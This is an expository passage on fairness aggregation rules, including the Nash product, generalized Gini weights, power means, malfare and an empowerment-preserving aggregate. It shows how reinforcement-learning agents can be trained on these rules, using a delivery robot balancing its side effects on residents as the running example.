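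Stakes do matter when one choice covers several issues, which creates what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory gives most weight to the money and the other to the killing. If she makes the decisions separately, each ends in a coin toss with an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she makes them together, the best compromise is to let two die and fund the work on extinction, which has a value of 9 under both. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way. A robot would face this problem if it planned its lift schedule and corridor route separately, and one resident cared mainly about the schedule and another about the route.

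Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should compare the plans they can decide on at that moment. Jenny can settle both questions at once, so she should. The reply works fairly well for a robot within one training episode, because its policy covers every decision in the episode. It helps less across episodes, since the designer decides where an episode ends, and a robot that starts afresh each morning cannot plan a trade-off between using the lift today and the corridor tomorrow.

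Kaczmarek and colleagues also use a different disagreement point. They give each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability, and depart from that division only when every theory benefits. Suppose a donor considers two theories equally likely, one favouring more births and the other fewer. If half the money goes to each cause, the effects cancel out and both theories get 0. If all of it goes to malaria nets, each gets 3, so the Nash product selects the nets. A designer could similarly give each resident a share of the robot's working time. This makes sense when the robot serves the residents, but it is harder to apply to blocked lifts and noise, where the residents may want no robot at all.

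Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, because the formula takes the logarithm of each theory's expected value, it treats dividing a budget between two causes as no better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. People who want to divide the money would probably be less happy with the coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version for indivisible choices that avoids randomizing. If the bargain still leaves the choice to a lottery, the person takes the option with the highest probability. For a robot with equally weighted bystanders, this would often mean following the majority's favourite plan.

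Computing the product for each outcome before averaging, as Fan and colleagues do, answers the objection more directly. Splitting one point equally between Ana and Cleo gives a product of 0.25, whereas tossing a coin for the whole point always gives 0. But if the point cannot be divided, giving it to Ana every day also scores 0, so this method does not favor the coin toss unless the robot counts what each of them has received over many days.

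## Rules between the sum and the minimum: generalized Gini and power means

The Nash product is one compromise between the sum rule and maximin, but the designer cannot adjust how much priority it gives the worst-off person. The generalized Gini rule and the power means have parameters for this.

### Weights that follow rank

The generalized Gini rule sorts people by level and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, each divided by 6 so that they add up to 1, P1 scores (3 × 10 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 50) / 6 = 30.

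| Plan | Levels from lowest to highest | Gini score |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10, 50, 50 | 30.0 |
| P2 | 16, 45, 45 | **30.5** |
| P3 | 20, 30, 45 | 27.5 |
| P4 | 17, 40, 50 | 30.2 |

P2 scores slightly better, so the robot follows it. The rule works equally well on losses if the largest loss gets the largest weight, and P2 still scores better.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, list three properties that make the rule fair and trace each to its formula:

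- Efficiency: raising one person's level without lowering anyone else's raises the score, because every weight is positive.
- Impartiality: exchanging two people's levels leaves the score unchanged, because the rule sorts the levels first.
- Equity: moving points from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them, because the weights decrease.

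For example, moving 5 points from Ana to Cleo under P1 raises the score from 30 to 30.8. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the rule as its standard welfare function because a plain sum has the first two properties but generally lacks the third.

Other rules appear as the weights approach certain limits:

| Weights, starting with the worst-off person | Resulting rule |
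|---|---|
| All equal | Sum |
| 1 for the lowest level, 0 for the rest | Maximin |
| Nearly 1 for the lowest level, the same tiny weight for the rest | Maximin, with ties broken by the sum |
| Each weight vastly larger than the next | Leximin |

Suppose each weight is r times the next. The robot follows P1 until r reaches about 1.42, P2 until about 3.62, P4 until about 3.77, and P3 after that. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on the preferences of several teachers, sets r to 2 when reporting how well a policy serves the teachers jointly. At that value, the robot follows P2.

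The repair for maximin in the third row of the table works badly when the agent cannot help the worst-off person. If Dina is in the building, with her level fixed at 5, she gets the large weight and everyone else gets the same tiny weight, so the robot follows P1, as it would under the sum rule. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Dina gets the 4, the other three residents keep the weights they had without her, and the robot stays with P2.

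### What happens when two people change places

Because weights are assigned by rank, a small change in someone's level can suddenly change that person's weight. Suppose Ana is at 50, Ben is at 40 and Cleo is below both. The robot can repeatedly raise Ben by one point by lowering Ana by 1.5 points. Ben has weight 2 and Ana has weight 1, so each trade adds 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to the weighted total. After four trades, both are at 44. A fifth would put Ana below Ben, so her loss would have weight 2 and his gain would have weight 1, and the total would fall by 2.

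The robot therefore stops where the two are equal. If Ana had lost 2.5 points in each trade instead, the robot would not have made any. The rule has one fixed rate of exchange between adjacent ranks, whether the gap is 30 points or a tenth of a point.

The score is continuous. Siddique and colleagues show that it equals the smallest weighted sum that any assignment of the weights to people can give. When two people have equal points, swapping their weights doesn't change the sum. But the rate at which the rule trades one person's points for another's can jump when their ranking changes, which matters for algorithms that learn from small changes in the score.

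Rank-based weights also let someone unaffected by a decision change its outcome. Suppose one plan leaves Ana at 30 and Ben at 62, and another leaves them at 40 and 45. If Cleo is at 20 under both plans, Ana's and Ben's weights are 2 and 1, and the second plan wins by 125 to 122 before adding Cleo's share. If Cleo is at 70 under both, their weights are 3 and 2, and the first plan wins by 214 to 210, even though neither plan has changed for Ana or Ben. A defender of the rule might answer that a concern for inequality should track a person's place in the whole distribution, but that is hard to justify to Ana, who gets 30 instead of 40 because Cleo is better off.

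### Power means of welfare levels

A power mean replaces rank with the level itself. For an exponent p,

M = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

A power mean with exponent p = 1 ranks plans as the sum does. Its ranking matches that of the Nash product in the limit as p approaches 0, and that of maximin as p approaches minus infinity. Some papers call the same family α-fairness and use the parameter α = 1 − p. In *FairDICE* (2025), for instance, α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives Nash, and larger values approach maximin.

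An extra point for someone at level u counts in proportion to u^(p−1), so a point for Cleo at 20 counts 2.5^(1−p) times as much as a point for Ana at 50. That is about 1.6 times as much when the exponent p is 0.5, 2.5 times when it is 0, and 6.25 times when it is −1. If two people have nearly equal levels, their points count almost equally, and the weights don't jump when one person overtakes the other.

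The robot follows P1 when the exponent is above about 0.70, P4 when it is between about 0.70 and −1.26, and P3 when it is lower. It never follows P2, which scores below P4 because P4 gives Cleo one more point and has the higher total. The Gini rule with weights 3, 2 and 1 ranks P2 above P4 because it gives the middle person's points twice the weight of the top person's. Under P4 those two people are at 40 and 50, and a power mean weights them that differently only when the exponent is about −2, where P3 already has the best score.

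Power means also place stricter requirements on the scale used to measure people's levels. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which comparisons between people different power means require. The sum requires a common unit, and a general power mean also requires a common zero. Adding 100 points to everyone's level switches a robot with an exponent of −2 from P3 to P4, because Cleo's 20 and Ana's 50 become 120 and 150, which are much closer in ratio. The Gini rule still picks P2. It also works with negative levels, such as those in the doll experiment, where power means are generally undefined.

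### Malfare, an aggregate of losses

Machine learning more often measures errors and losses than benefits. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, therefore defines malfare, a measure of a group's overall harm, by adapting the axioms that economists use for welfare. For people with equal weights, they amount to this:

- If one person's loss grows and nobody's shrinks, malfare rises.
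- It does not matter who bears which loss.
- Small changes in the losses do not cause sudden reversals in the ranking.
- A person who loses the same amount under two plans does not affect how they compare.
- Multiplying every loss by the same number multiplies malfare by that number.
- If everyone loses 1, malfare is 1.
- Making losses more equal around the same average never increases malfare.

Only power means of the losses with an exponent of at least 1 satisfy all of these axioms. If the same axioms are applied to welfare levels, with the last one reversed so that more equal levels never lower welfare, the exponent must be at most 1. Unless its weights are all equal, the generalized Gini rule breaks the fourth axiom, as Cleo's influence on the choice between Ana and Ben shows.

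With an exponent of 2, malfare is the square root of the average squared loss:

| Plan | Losses (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Sum of squared losses | Malfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0, 0, 10 | 100 | 5.8 |
| P2 | 5, 5, 4 | **66** | **4.7** |
| P3 | 20, 5, 0 | 425 | 11.9 |
| P4 | 0, 10, 3 | 109 | 6.0 |

P2 wins, and it wins with every exponent above about 1.45. Below that the robot follows P1, as it does under the sum.

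Squaring also corrects the two faults of the sum that fixed weights could not correct together. Ana losing 30 points alone now counts for 900, while Ana and Ben losing 16 each counts for 512, so the robot spreads the loss. It would do the same for Ben if the roles were reversed. The noisy route, which takes 8 points from each of 10 residents, counts for 640, while the quiet route, which takes 1 point from each of 90, counts for 90, so the robot takes the quiet route. But like other rules that use losses, malfare ignores Cleo's lower starting level.

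Cousins tested how the exponent shifts errors between groups by training a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The five racial groups were weighted by their share of the data, which was 85 percent white. With an exponent of 1, the classifier did poorly for small and marginalized groups. Raising the exponent first helped mainly Black people, who were 9.6 percent of the data. Native Americans had even higher losses but were only 1 percent of the data, and their losses fell sharply only at larger exponents. Losses for white and Asian people generally rose. The order of improvement suggests that population weights can keep a small, high-loss group from gaining much until the exponent is large, which is a reason to give every bystander the same weight before choosing an exponent.

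### Why welfare and malfare are not mirror images

Minimizing malfare is the same as maximizing welfare with the signs changed for the sum, and also for maximin if everyone has the same baseline. Cousins shows that the equivalence fails everywhere in between.

Power means need numbers that are zero or above, and changing the sign of a loss gives a negative one. Subtracting each loss from a large constant avoids negative numbers, but the result then depends on the constant, which is arbitrary. As the constant grows, the power mean ranks plans more like the plain sum does. The offset in the Nash product had the same effect.

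The two families also differ in how they weigh large losses against small ones. If all residents start at 50, one resident losing 10 points is as bad as 10 residents losing 1 point each under the sum, about 11 under the Nash product, and 100 with squared losses. The Nash figure is close to the sum's because falling from 50 to 40 is a fairly modest proportional change.

The Nash product becomes the stricter rule when a loss takes someone to zero. If one resident falls from 50 to 0, the product is zero, and no number of small losses to others is as bad. Squaring the losses instead gives 2,500, so 2,501 people losing one point each would be worse. Malfare with a moderate exponent is therefore very lenient about small inconveniences, but it offers no absolute protection against ruin. That leniency seems right for a delivery robot, whose ordinary effects are small delays, but a separate limit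 should cover disasters.

The generalized Gini rule does not have this asymmetry. It gives the same ranking whether it is applied to losses or to their negatives, because sorting puts the largest loss in the worst-off position either way. Malfare, however, is easier than welfare to estimate from a limited sample.

### Protecting a person's last bit of choice

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the entries are people's power in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two certain outcomes and zero is no choice. Writing I for each person's power, the robot's aggregate is

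P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)), with ξ greater than 0

The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. If one person has one bit less than another, a small gain to that person gets 2^ξ times as much weight. The sum inside the aggregate has the same form as the exponential approximation to leximin from Abernethy and colleagues, so as ξ grows very large, the ranking again comes to depend only on the worst-off person. Since 2^I is roughly the number of goals a person can attain, P also ranks outcomes as a power mean of those numbers with exponent −ξ.

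Heitzig and Potham derive the formula in three steps. They first require that P

- depends only on individual power, and not on who has it,
- is continuous and rises whenever anyone's power rises,
- ranks two situations without regard to people whose power is the same in both,
- stays the same when a person with unlimited power joins the group.

Under these conditions, P must be a function of a sum in which each person's term depends only on her own power.

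The second step fixes the shape of each term. Delaying everyone's goals by the same factor must not change the ranking. Also, either a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, or there must be some loss to one person that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up. Either of these two requirements, combined with the others, leaves only −2^(−ξI), up to a constant factor. When one person faces two independent situations, her total power must be the sum of her power in each, which explains the logarithm outside.

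One consequence is a guarantee about the last bit. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, taking one person from one bit to zero cannot be outweighed by raising k others from one bit each, however far they rise. The proof takes two lines, because a larger sum inside the logarithm means a lower P:

Before: the k + 1 people contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 2^ξ × 2^(−ξ) = 1.

Afterwards, the person with no power contributes 2⁰ = 1 and the k others still contribute more than zero, so the sum is larger than before.

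The guarantee holds against one other person when ξ = 1 and against three when ξ = 2. In the 2025 version of the work, Heitzig and Potham recommended a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit, and 1 is the smallest value for which the guarantee holds against even one other person.

Just past the limit, small gains to others are enough to end the protection. With ξ = 1 and two others, the sum starts at 1.5. If each of the two rises to just over two bits, the sum falls below 1.5, and the robot will take the last bit. With ξ = 2, the same happens when four others rise to just over two bits each. So a robot with ξ = 2 would leave one resident with no choice to take four others from two options each to five.

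Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and they appeal to minimal individual rights. That idea fits their rule only partly, because a right to some minimum of choice would normally hold however many people stood to gain from violating it, whereas under their rule the protection depends on that number. Protecting one resident against a thousand others would take a ξ of about 10. Each missing bit would then multiply a person's weight by 1,024, and the robot would behave much like a maximin agent, with the same fixation. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of power would express a right more directly and leave ξ free for ordinary trade-offs.

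### Setting the parameter from a stated trade-off

Few people have an opinion about exponents, but most can compare two outcomes, and each rule turns a suitable comparison into a parameter.

For malfare, the designer can set the exponent by deciding how many small losses are as bad as one loss m times as large. If the answer is k, the exponent is log k / log m. A designer who judges one 10-point loss to be as bad as 100 one-point losses would use an exponent of 2. The robot switches from P1 to P2 when the number of one-point losses judged as bad as one 10-point loss passes about 28.

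To set the exponent for a power mean of levels, a designer chooses how many of Ana's points at 50 should be worth one of Cleo's at 20. Choosing 5 gives an exponent of about −0.76, and the robot follows P4, while choosing 10 gives about −1.5, and it follows P3. For the Gini rule, the chosen number is the ratio of two weights. For Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, a designer who wants the last bit to be safe from k others needs a ξ of at least log₂(k + 1).

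A power mean is also the level that, if everyone had it, the rule would count as equally good. With an exponent of −1, P1 has a power mean of 21.4 and an average of 36.7. Cousins points out that the proportional gap between the two figures, here 42 percent, is the Atkinson index, an established measure of inequality. This rule ranks a building where everyone has 22 above P1, so a designer who would not exchange P1 for that building has chosen too low an exponent.

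The parameter can also come from past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) infers the exponent from a decision-maker's choices between pairs of outcomes, and suggests applying this to a charity whose food deliveries affect 18 stakeholders. If everyone's weight is known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, but learning the weights as well takes far more comparisons.

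In the robot's case, preferring P4 to P1 shows that the exponent is below 0.70, and preferring P4 to P3 shows that it is above −1.26. No exponent fits a preference for P2 over P4. Someone with that preference may be thinking about losses or ranks, and fitting a power mean to their choices would mean treating their disagreement with the rule as noise.

### Against a single value

A designer who settles one trade-off also settles many others. The exponent of −0.76 came from comparing levels of 20 and 50. For someone at level 2, the same exponent makes one point worth about 285 of Ana's. A designer may accept the first ratio but reject the second, and no other exponent will satisfy both judgments. Asking the designer about several pairs of levels, including extreme ones, is safer, and a conflict between the answers should be treated as evidence that the family of rules is wrong for the case.

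Gini weights have a similar problem when the number of people changes. Extending the weights 3, 2, 1 to a hundred residents as 100, 99, 98 and so on makes the worst-off person count only 1 percent more than the next. If the weights 4, 2, 1 are extended by further halving, the eleventh-worst-off person gets about a thousandth of the worst-off person's weight, so most residents hardly count.

Stakeholders may also disagree about which exponent to use, so Kim and colleagues compute a small portfolio of policies. For every exponent from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. Their algorithm finds the best policy for a very low exponent, searches for the highest exponent at which that policy is still guaranteed to achieve that fraction, and repeats from there. In a public health example with a required fraction of 60 percent,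 three policies were enough, and they favoured different age and education groups.

For the robot, P4 alone achieves at least 85 percent of the best score at every exponent, and P3 and P4 together achieve at least 97 percent. This is a fairly strong argument for P4 if the designer is unsure of the exponent but sure that the rule should be a power mean of levels. It doesn't help a designer who is unsure whether to count levels or losses. The portfolio does not include P2, which has the lowest malfare for most exponents.

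## Training an agent on a fairness rule

So far the robot has chosen among four finished plans, which any rule can rank. A trained agent chooses many small actions, and standard algorithms evaluate each one by adding up the rewards that follow it. The sum rule works with this method, but most other rules don't, because scoring the bystanders' total losses generally gives a different result from scoring the losses at each step and adding up the scores.

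### When rewards build up over time

Suppose the robot saves Ana 10 minutes in the morning and Cleo 10 minutes in the afternoon. If we apply maximin to the day's totals, we get min(10, 10) = 10. If we apply it at each step and add up the results, we get min(10, 0) + min(0, 10) = 0, so an agent trained on the step-by-step scores would get no reward for helping either person.

Standard algorithms also assume that the best action depends only on the current state, but under a fairness rule it can also depend on the rewards users have already received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues' 2026 paper, one user has 10 points and another has none, and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 for the lower total and 0.2 for the higher, the new rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours the equal split. But the full totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10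 and 7, so the agent should give all 10 points to the second user. If the second user had started with the 10 points instead, the scores would be 4 and 7, and the equal split would be better.

The considerate agent avoids this problem because it receives F only once, when it reaches a terminal state, and F depends only on that state. A learning algorithm can therefore use F as an ordinary reward. The designer can replace the sum with the minimum, the Nash product or the Gini rule by changing one function, and Q-learning still works.

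This design has two requirements. The agent has to finish, and Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will if there is no discounting, every step costs it something, and it can reach an end from any state. Never finishing then costs infinitely much, which is worse than any finite F. The bystanders also have to wait until the agent has finished before they act. For agents that act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues propose a different reward:

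R = α₁·r₁ + α₂·(agent 2's expected reward at this step) + α₃·(agent 3's expected reward at this step) + …

This is a weighted sum, so the standard algorithms work with it. Replacing it with the smallest reward at each step would bring back the problem with Ana's morning and Cleo's afternoon.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, show how to turn a rule on totals back into rewards for single steps. The agent's state includes a running total for each person, and the reward for a step is the change in the rule's score:

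reward = G(totals after the step) − G(totals before the step)

Here G is the aggregation rule. When the agent adds up these differences, everything cancels except the final score. In the example with the saved minutes, the robot gets 0 in the morning and 10 in the afternoon.

The same method works for losses. If the penalty at each step is the increase in the largest total loss suffered by any one person, a robot that takes ten points from Cleo one at a time is penalized 10 in total, while one that takes a point from each of ten people is penalized only 1. But the agent has far more states to learn about, because the same corridor counts as a different state for every combination of past losses.

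### Expected totals and expected scores

When outcomes depend on chance, the designer can apply the rule before or after averaging:

- Score of the expected totals: G(expected total of each person)
- Expected score: the average of G(actual totals) over everything that might happen

Under the sum rule, the expected score equals the score of the bystanders' expected outcomes. Under a rule that favours equality, such as maximin or the Gini rule, the expected score is never higher than the score of the expected outcomes.

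A two-step example in *AETDICE* shows how much the score of the expected totals can differ from the expected score under the Nash product. Totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for its three actions reproduce the paper's scores. Choosing the first and third actions with equal probability gives expected totals of (5, 5), whose product is 25, although the actual product is always 9. The second action always gives a product of 16. An agent that maximizes the score of the expected totals therefore randomizes between the first and third actions, while one that maximizes the expected score takes the second.

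In their work on portfolios of policies, Kim and colleagues recommend using the expected score when a single run matters most, and the score of the expected totals when the agent runs many times and the rewards accumulate. A robot that meets the same residents every day could use the score of the expected totals, since good and bad days may even out for each resident. A robot that passes strangers once should probably use the expected score.

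A designer might not expect the considerate agent's terminal reward to depend on when a chance event happens. Take the earlier coin toss that gives one resident 20 points and the other 10. If the coin falls before the robot finishes, the maximin version of F is 10. If it falls afterwards, F is 15, because each resident's value function averages over the toss. A maximin robot therefore earns more by finishing before the toss, even though the residents face the same lottery either way.

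The main experiments differ on this point. They include the maximin training in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024).

| Work | Rule | What the agent maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Siddique and colleagues, 2020 | Gini | Expected score in one algorithm, score of the expected totals in two |
| Fan and colleagues, 2023 | Nash | Expected score |
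| Park and colleagues, 2024 | Maximin | Score of the expected totals |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Power means | Expected score in one environment, score of the expected totals in two |
| Siddique and colleagues, 2026 | Gini | Score of the expected totals, as the paper states its goal |

The two objectives are easy to confuse. The 2026 paper says Fan and colleagues applied their rule to expected totals, but they explicitly chose the expected score.

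### Gini training

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms to the generalized Gini rule. One was deep Q-learning, in which a neural network predicts the future total that each action leads to. Their version predicts a separate total for each user and learns in four steps:

1. The agent takes an action and records each user's reward and the next state.
2. For every action available in the next state, it adds the rewards just received to the discounted future totals that the network predicts.
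3. It finds the action whose list of sums has the highest Gini score.
4. It moves the network's prediction for the original action towards that list.

The other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in the network would affect the expected total and make the changes that raise it. The Gini versions estimate this effect separately for each user, rank the users by expected total, and add up the estimates, giving the most weight to the user with the lowest total. Each update is the same as for a weighted sum, except that the weights change whenever two users swap ranks. These two versions can also learn to randomize, which the Q-learning version cannot.

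A fair plan can also stop looking fair halfway through. In a three-state example from Siddique and colleagues, the best plan from the first state chooses "up" in the second, but an agent starting in the second state would choose "down". Similarly, a robot might plan to help Ana in the morning and Cleo in the afternoon, then change the plan at noon if it recalculated without counting the morning's help. The conflict disappears when the agent maximizes a long-run average per step, provided it can always return to the states that matter.

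Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on three tasks. The agent had to balance the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, control the traffic lights at a junction with four approaches, or share bandwidth among 16 computers. Each Gini weight was half the one before it. In all three tasks, the Gini versions achieved higher Gini scores than the originals, as expected, since they trained on that score. They also reduced the relative spread between users and, in the conservation task, raised the lower population density, which is better evidence of fairness. However, their average results were somewhat worse. At the junction, for example, average waiting times were longer than with the standard algorithms.

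The junction is the closest of the three to a side-effect problem because its rewards are negative waiting times. The Gini rule can handle these negative rewards without an offset.

### Nash training and the hardness result

Fan and colleagues prove that the expected Nash score is hard to maximize even when the environment is deterministic. If an agent passes a row of items and must give each one to some user, finding the best policy is the same as dividing indivisible items to maximize the Nash product. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm for that problem can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best.

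The score of the expected totals is easier to maximize because an agent that may randomize can treat the items as divisible. Giving someone a 30 percent chance of an item counts as giving them 30 percent of it in the expected total.

Fan and colleagues also show why an agent that maximizes the expected score needs memory. In their example, adapted to the building, one of the three residents gets a point at random. The robot must then give one point each to two residents, but the state doesn't show who got the first point. If the robot remembers, it leaves that resident out, so everyone ends up with 1 point and the Nash score is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right resident only a third of the time, and otherwise somebody ends up with 0 points, which makes the Nash score 0. Its expected score is therefore 1/3, and with n residents it would be 1/n.

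The robot would not need a memory to maximize the score of the expected totals. Leaving out a random resident gives each resident an expected total of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so the score is already 1. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that this objective always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, as long as the policy may randomize.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, works as follows:

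1. A table holds a list of predicted future totals, one per user, for each state and action.
2. The agent keeps a running total of what each user has received.
3. It usually takes the action for which the running totals plus the discounted predictions have the highest Nash score, and occasionally takes a random one.
4. It updates the table with the rewards received and the predictions for the best next action, where "best" ignores the running totals.

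The last step makes the method an approximation, because the table's predictions assume that the agent acts without memory from then on, but the agent does use its memory when it acts.

The convergence proof also has a gap because it assumes that two similar tables remain at least as similar after an update, which can fail when two actions nearly tie. If the predictions are (4, 1) for one action and (1, 4) for another, a tiny change in either can reverse the choice and move the next prediction by almost 3 points. The table may still converge in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

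In one of the tests, a taxi that carried one passenger at a time served several routes. The researchers compared Welfare Q-Learning with three alternatives and averaged the results over 50 runs:

- A weighted sum, with the weights that gave the highest Nash score, had the lowest Nash score of all because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route.
- The same table without running totals did worse on both the Nash score and the total.
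- A policy that switched between routes every 227 steps came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but the researchers had to search for that interval.

In the other test, agents collected gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords, but when the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture in both cases, so the rule remained insensitive to units after training.

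Fan and colleagues allowed only policies whose totals never became negative, and added a small constant inside the logarithm in case a total was zero. The method would need an offset to train an agent whose bystanders lose a point per step.

For the expected score, the step-by-step reward in *AETDICE* is more flexible than a special update rule. An existing algorithm needs little change because the reward already includes the fairness rule. The agent can also learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so a designer could train a robot without first letting it block real corridors. The paper's full method covers both objectives by applying one rule to each run and another to the expected results.

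### Maximin training and randomized policies

An agent trained on maximin may need to randomize. Park and colleagues use an example with a single state and three actions, which give two users (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at each step. If the agent always takes the same action, the worse-off user gets at most 1 point per step. If it chooses between the first two actions with equal probability, each user gets 1.5 points per step on average.

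No weighted sum with fixed weights selects (1, 1), because for any weights that add up to 1, one of the other two actions scores at least 1.5. With equal weights, those two actions tie, and an ordinary algorithm picks one of them, which leaves a user with nothing. The right weights therefore give the best maximin score but not the policy that achieves it.

Park and colleagues deal with ties by adding a small reward for randomness. The agent then takes each of the two good actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), where α is the size of that reward. With α = 0.1, the probability is about 0.498.

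To find the weights, they use the fact that the best weighted total is never below the best maximin score, and equals it when the weights make that total as low as possible. Their algorithm therefore searches for the least favourable weights:

1. Start with equal weights and train a Q-network on the weighted sum of the rewards.
2. Copy the network several times and train each copy briefly with slightly different weights.
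3. Fit a straight-line relationship between the weights and the predicted totals.
4. Shift the weights in the direction that lowers the total, which usually means towards users who are doing badly.
5. Continue training the main network with the new weights, and repeat.

About 20 copies were enough in the traffic test. Without the weight updates, the results resembled those of an agent trained on the average.

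The experiments compared the algorithm with deep Q-learning on the average reward and with a version of the 2020 Gini method that uses the minimum. In a four-room maze, the agent could collect one item for the first user and three for the second. The traffic test measured negative waiting time on four roads.

| Algorithm | Maze, first user (max. 1) | Maze, second user (max. 3) | Traffic, worst road |
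|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.96 | 2.88 | −1,455 |
| Average reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | −2,397 |
| Minimum in the Gini method | 0.64 | 0.60 | −1,837 |

The maze is a weak test of fairness, because the agent can collect all four items and so never has to choose between the users. It does show a practical problem with training directly on the minimum, which stays at zero until the agent has found something for both users. This rarely happens early in training, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

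The traffic test involves a conflict between roads. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for the busy northern and southern roads and 0.15 and 0.12 for the others. It reduced the standard deviation between roads to 175, from 937 under the average reward. But each road counts as one entry however many drivers use it. If a busy road and a quiet one have nearly equal total waiting times, drivers on the quiet road wait longer on average, so the rule does not necessarily treat drivers fairly.

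Randomizing is harder to defend when the agent imposes losses. Suppose the delivery robot minimizes the largest expected loss of any resident and may choose a plan at random each day. It does best by following P2 with probability 10/11 and P1 with probability 1/11. Each resident's expected loss is then about 4.5 points, slightly less than the 5 points that Ana and Ben lose under P2 alone. But on about one day in eleven, Cleo loses half of what she has. If the robot instead minimizes the expected value of each day's largest loss, it always follows P2, because that value is 5 points under P2 and about 5.5 under the mixture.

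### Training a set of policies

More recent methods train several policies at once, so that the designer can compare them before choosing. The power-mean portfolios that Kim and colleagues built in 2025 are one example. If f is the fraction of the best possible score that a portfolio must achieve, their algorithm starts at the exponent

−log N / log(1/f)

where N is the number of people. For three residents and a fraction of 90 percent, this is about −10.4. At that exponent, the power mean exceeds the lowest level by at most a ninth, so the policy that is best there also achieves at least 90 percent of the best maximin score. The designer never has to solve the maximin problem itself.

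They tested the method on a taxi with four routes, aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and phone calls from health workers to participants in an Indian maternal health programme. The table's third column gives the fraction of the best score that the portfolio achieves at its worst exponent. The last column gives the same figure for portfolios of equal size built from random exponents.

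| Task | Policies in portfolio | Worst fraction achieved | Optimization problems solved | Random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 4 | 99.8% | 43 | 88.8% |
| Health calls | 2 | 98.2% | 7 | 94.1% |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% | 44 | 65% |
| Taxi | 8 | 87% | 118 | 67% |

The portfolio of eight taxi policies fell short of its 90 percent target. The guarantee depends on finding the best policy for each exponent, which training didn't always do. A version that needs less computation, and picks each new exponent where the portfolio appears weakest, achieved 92 percent in the taxi task after solving only three optimization problems.

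The researchers solved each problem by picking the best policy from a finite set they had already trained. Training a new policy for each problem would take much more computation. The theory also requires every reward to be positive, which excludes penalties for lost steps.

In 2026, Siddique and colleagues replaced their separately trained Gini policies with one network that takes the weights as an input. The network is trained on many randomly chosen lists of weights, so a designer can later enter a new list without retraining it. They compared a basic version, a version with running totals, and a version that also randomizes.

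The three tasks were conserving otters and abalone, collecting three kinds of resources on a grid, and advertising seven products in an online shop. All three versions achieved higher Gini scores than three existing methods that learn sets of policies without a fairness rule. Running totals improved the score in the conservation task, and randomizing improved it further. But in the resource task, the randomized version had a larger relative spread between resources because it collected much more of the most plentiful one.

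The paper also measures how much of the range of possible outcomes each set of policies covers. The randomized version had the highest score in all three tasks, but in the online shop its lead over the best existing method (10.62 to 10.55) was far smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 2 points for each.

Siddique and colleagues credit the running totals with making policies fairer, but they proved in 2020 that a policy that can randomize needs no memory to maximize the score of the expected totals. The benefit probably arose because the basic version could not randomize. Their theorem that some Gini-best policy is also best for some weighted sum depends on randomizing too. With the actions (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores per step are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The third action is the best of the three, but no weighted sum selects it, so the theorem holds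 only if the agent may mix the other two.

### How far the results carry over to side effects

The mathematics carries over best from benefits to losses. An agent that imposes losses over many steps has the same difficulty with totals, must choose between the same two objectives, and may also need memory or randomness. The step-by-step reward from *AETDICE* works for both losses and benefits if the rule can handle the numbers.

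The experimental results carry over less well. In nearly all the experiments, the agent's only task is to serve the people or goals on its list, and fairness means dividing its services among them. A considerate agent has its own task, which is not on the list, and the fairness rule competes with that task. An experiment with a taxi serving four routes therefore cannot show how much longer a delivery robot should take to spare Cleo a loss.

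These agents also have no baseline for measuring losses. The traffic controllers come closest to imposing losses, but their waiting times count from zero. Somebody has to wait at a junction whatever the controller does, and nobody compares the wait with what it would have been under another controller. The experiments therefore can't show the difference between protecting people from losses and raising the lowest level, which is what separates P2 from P3.

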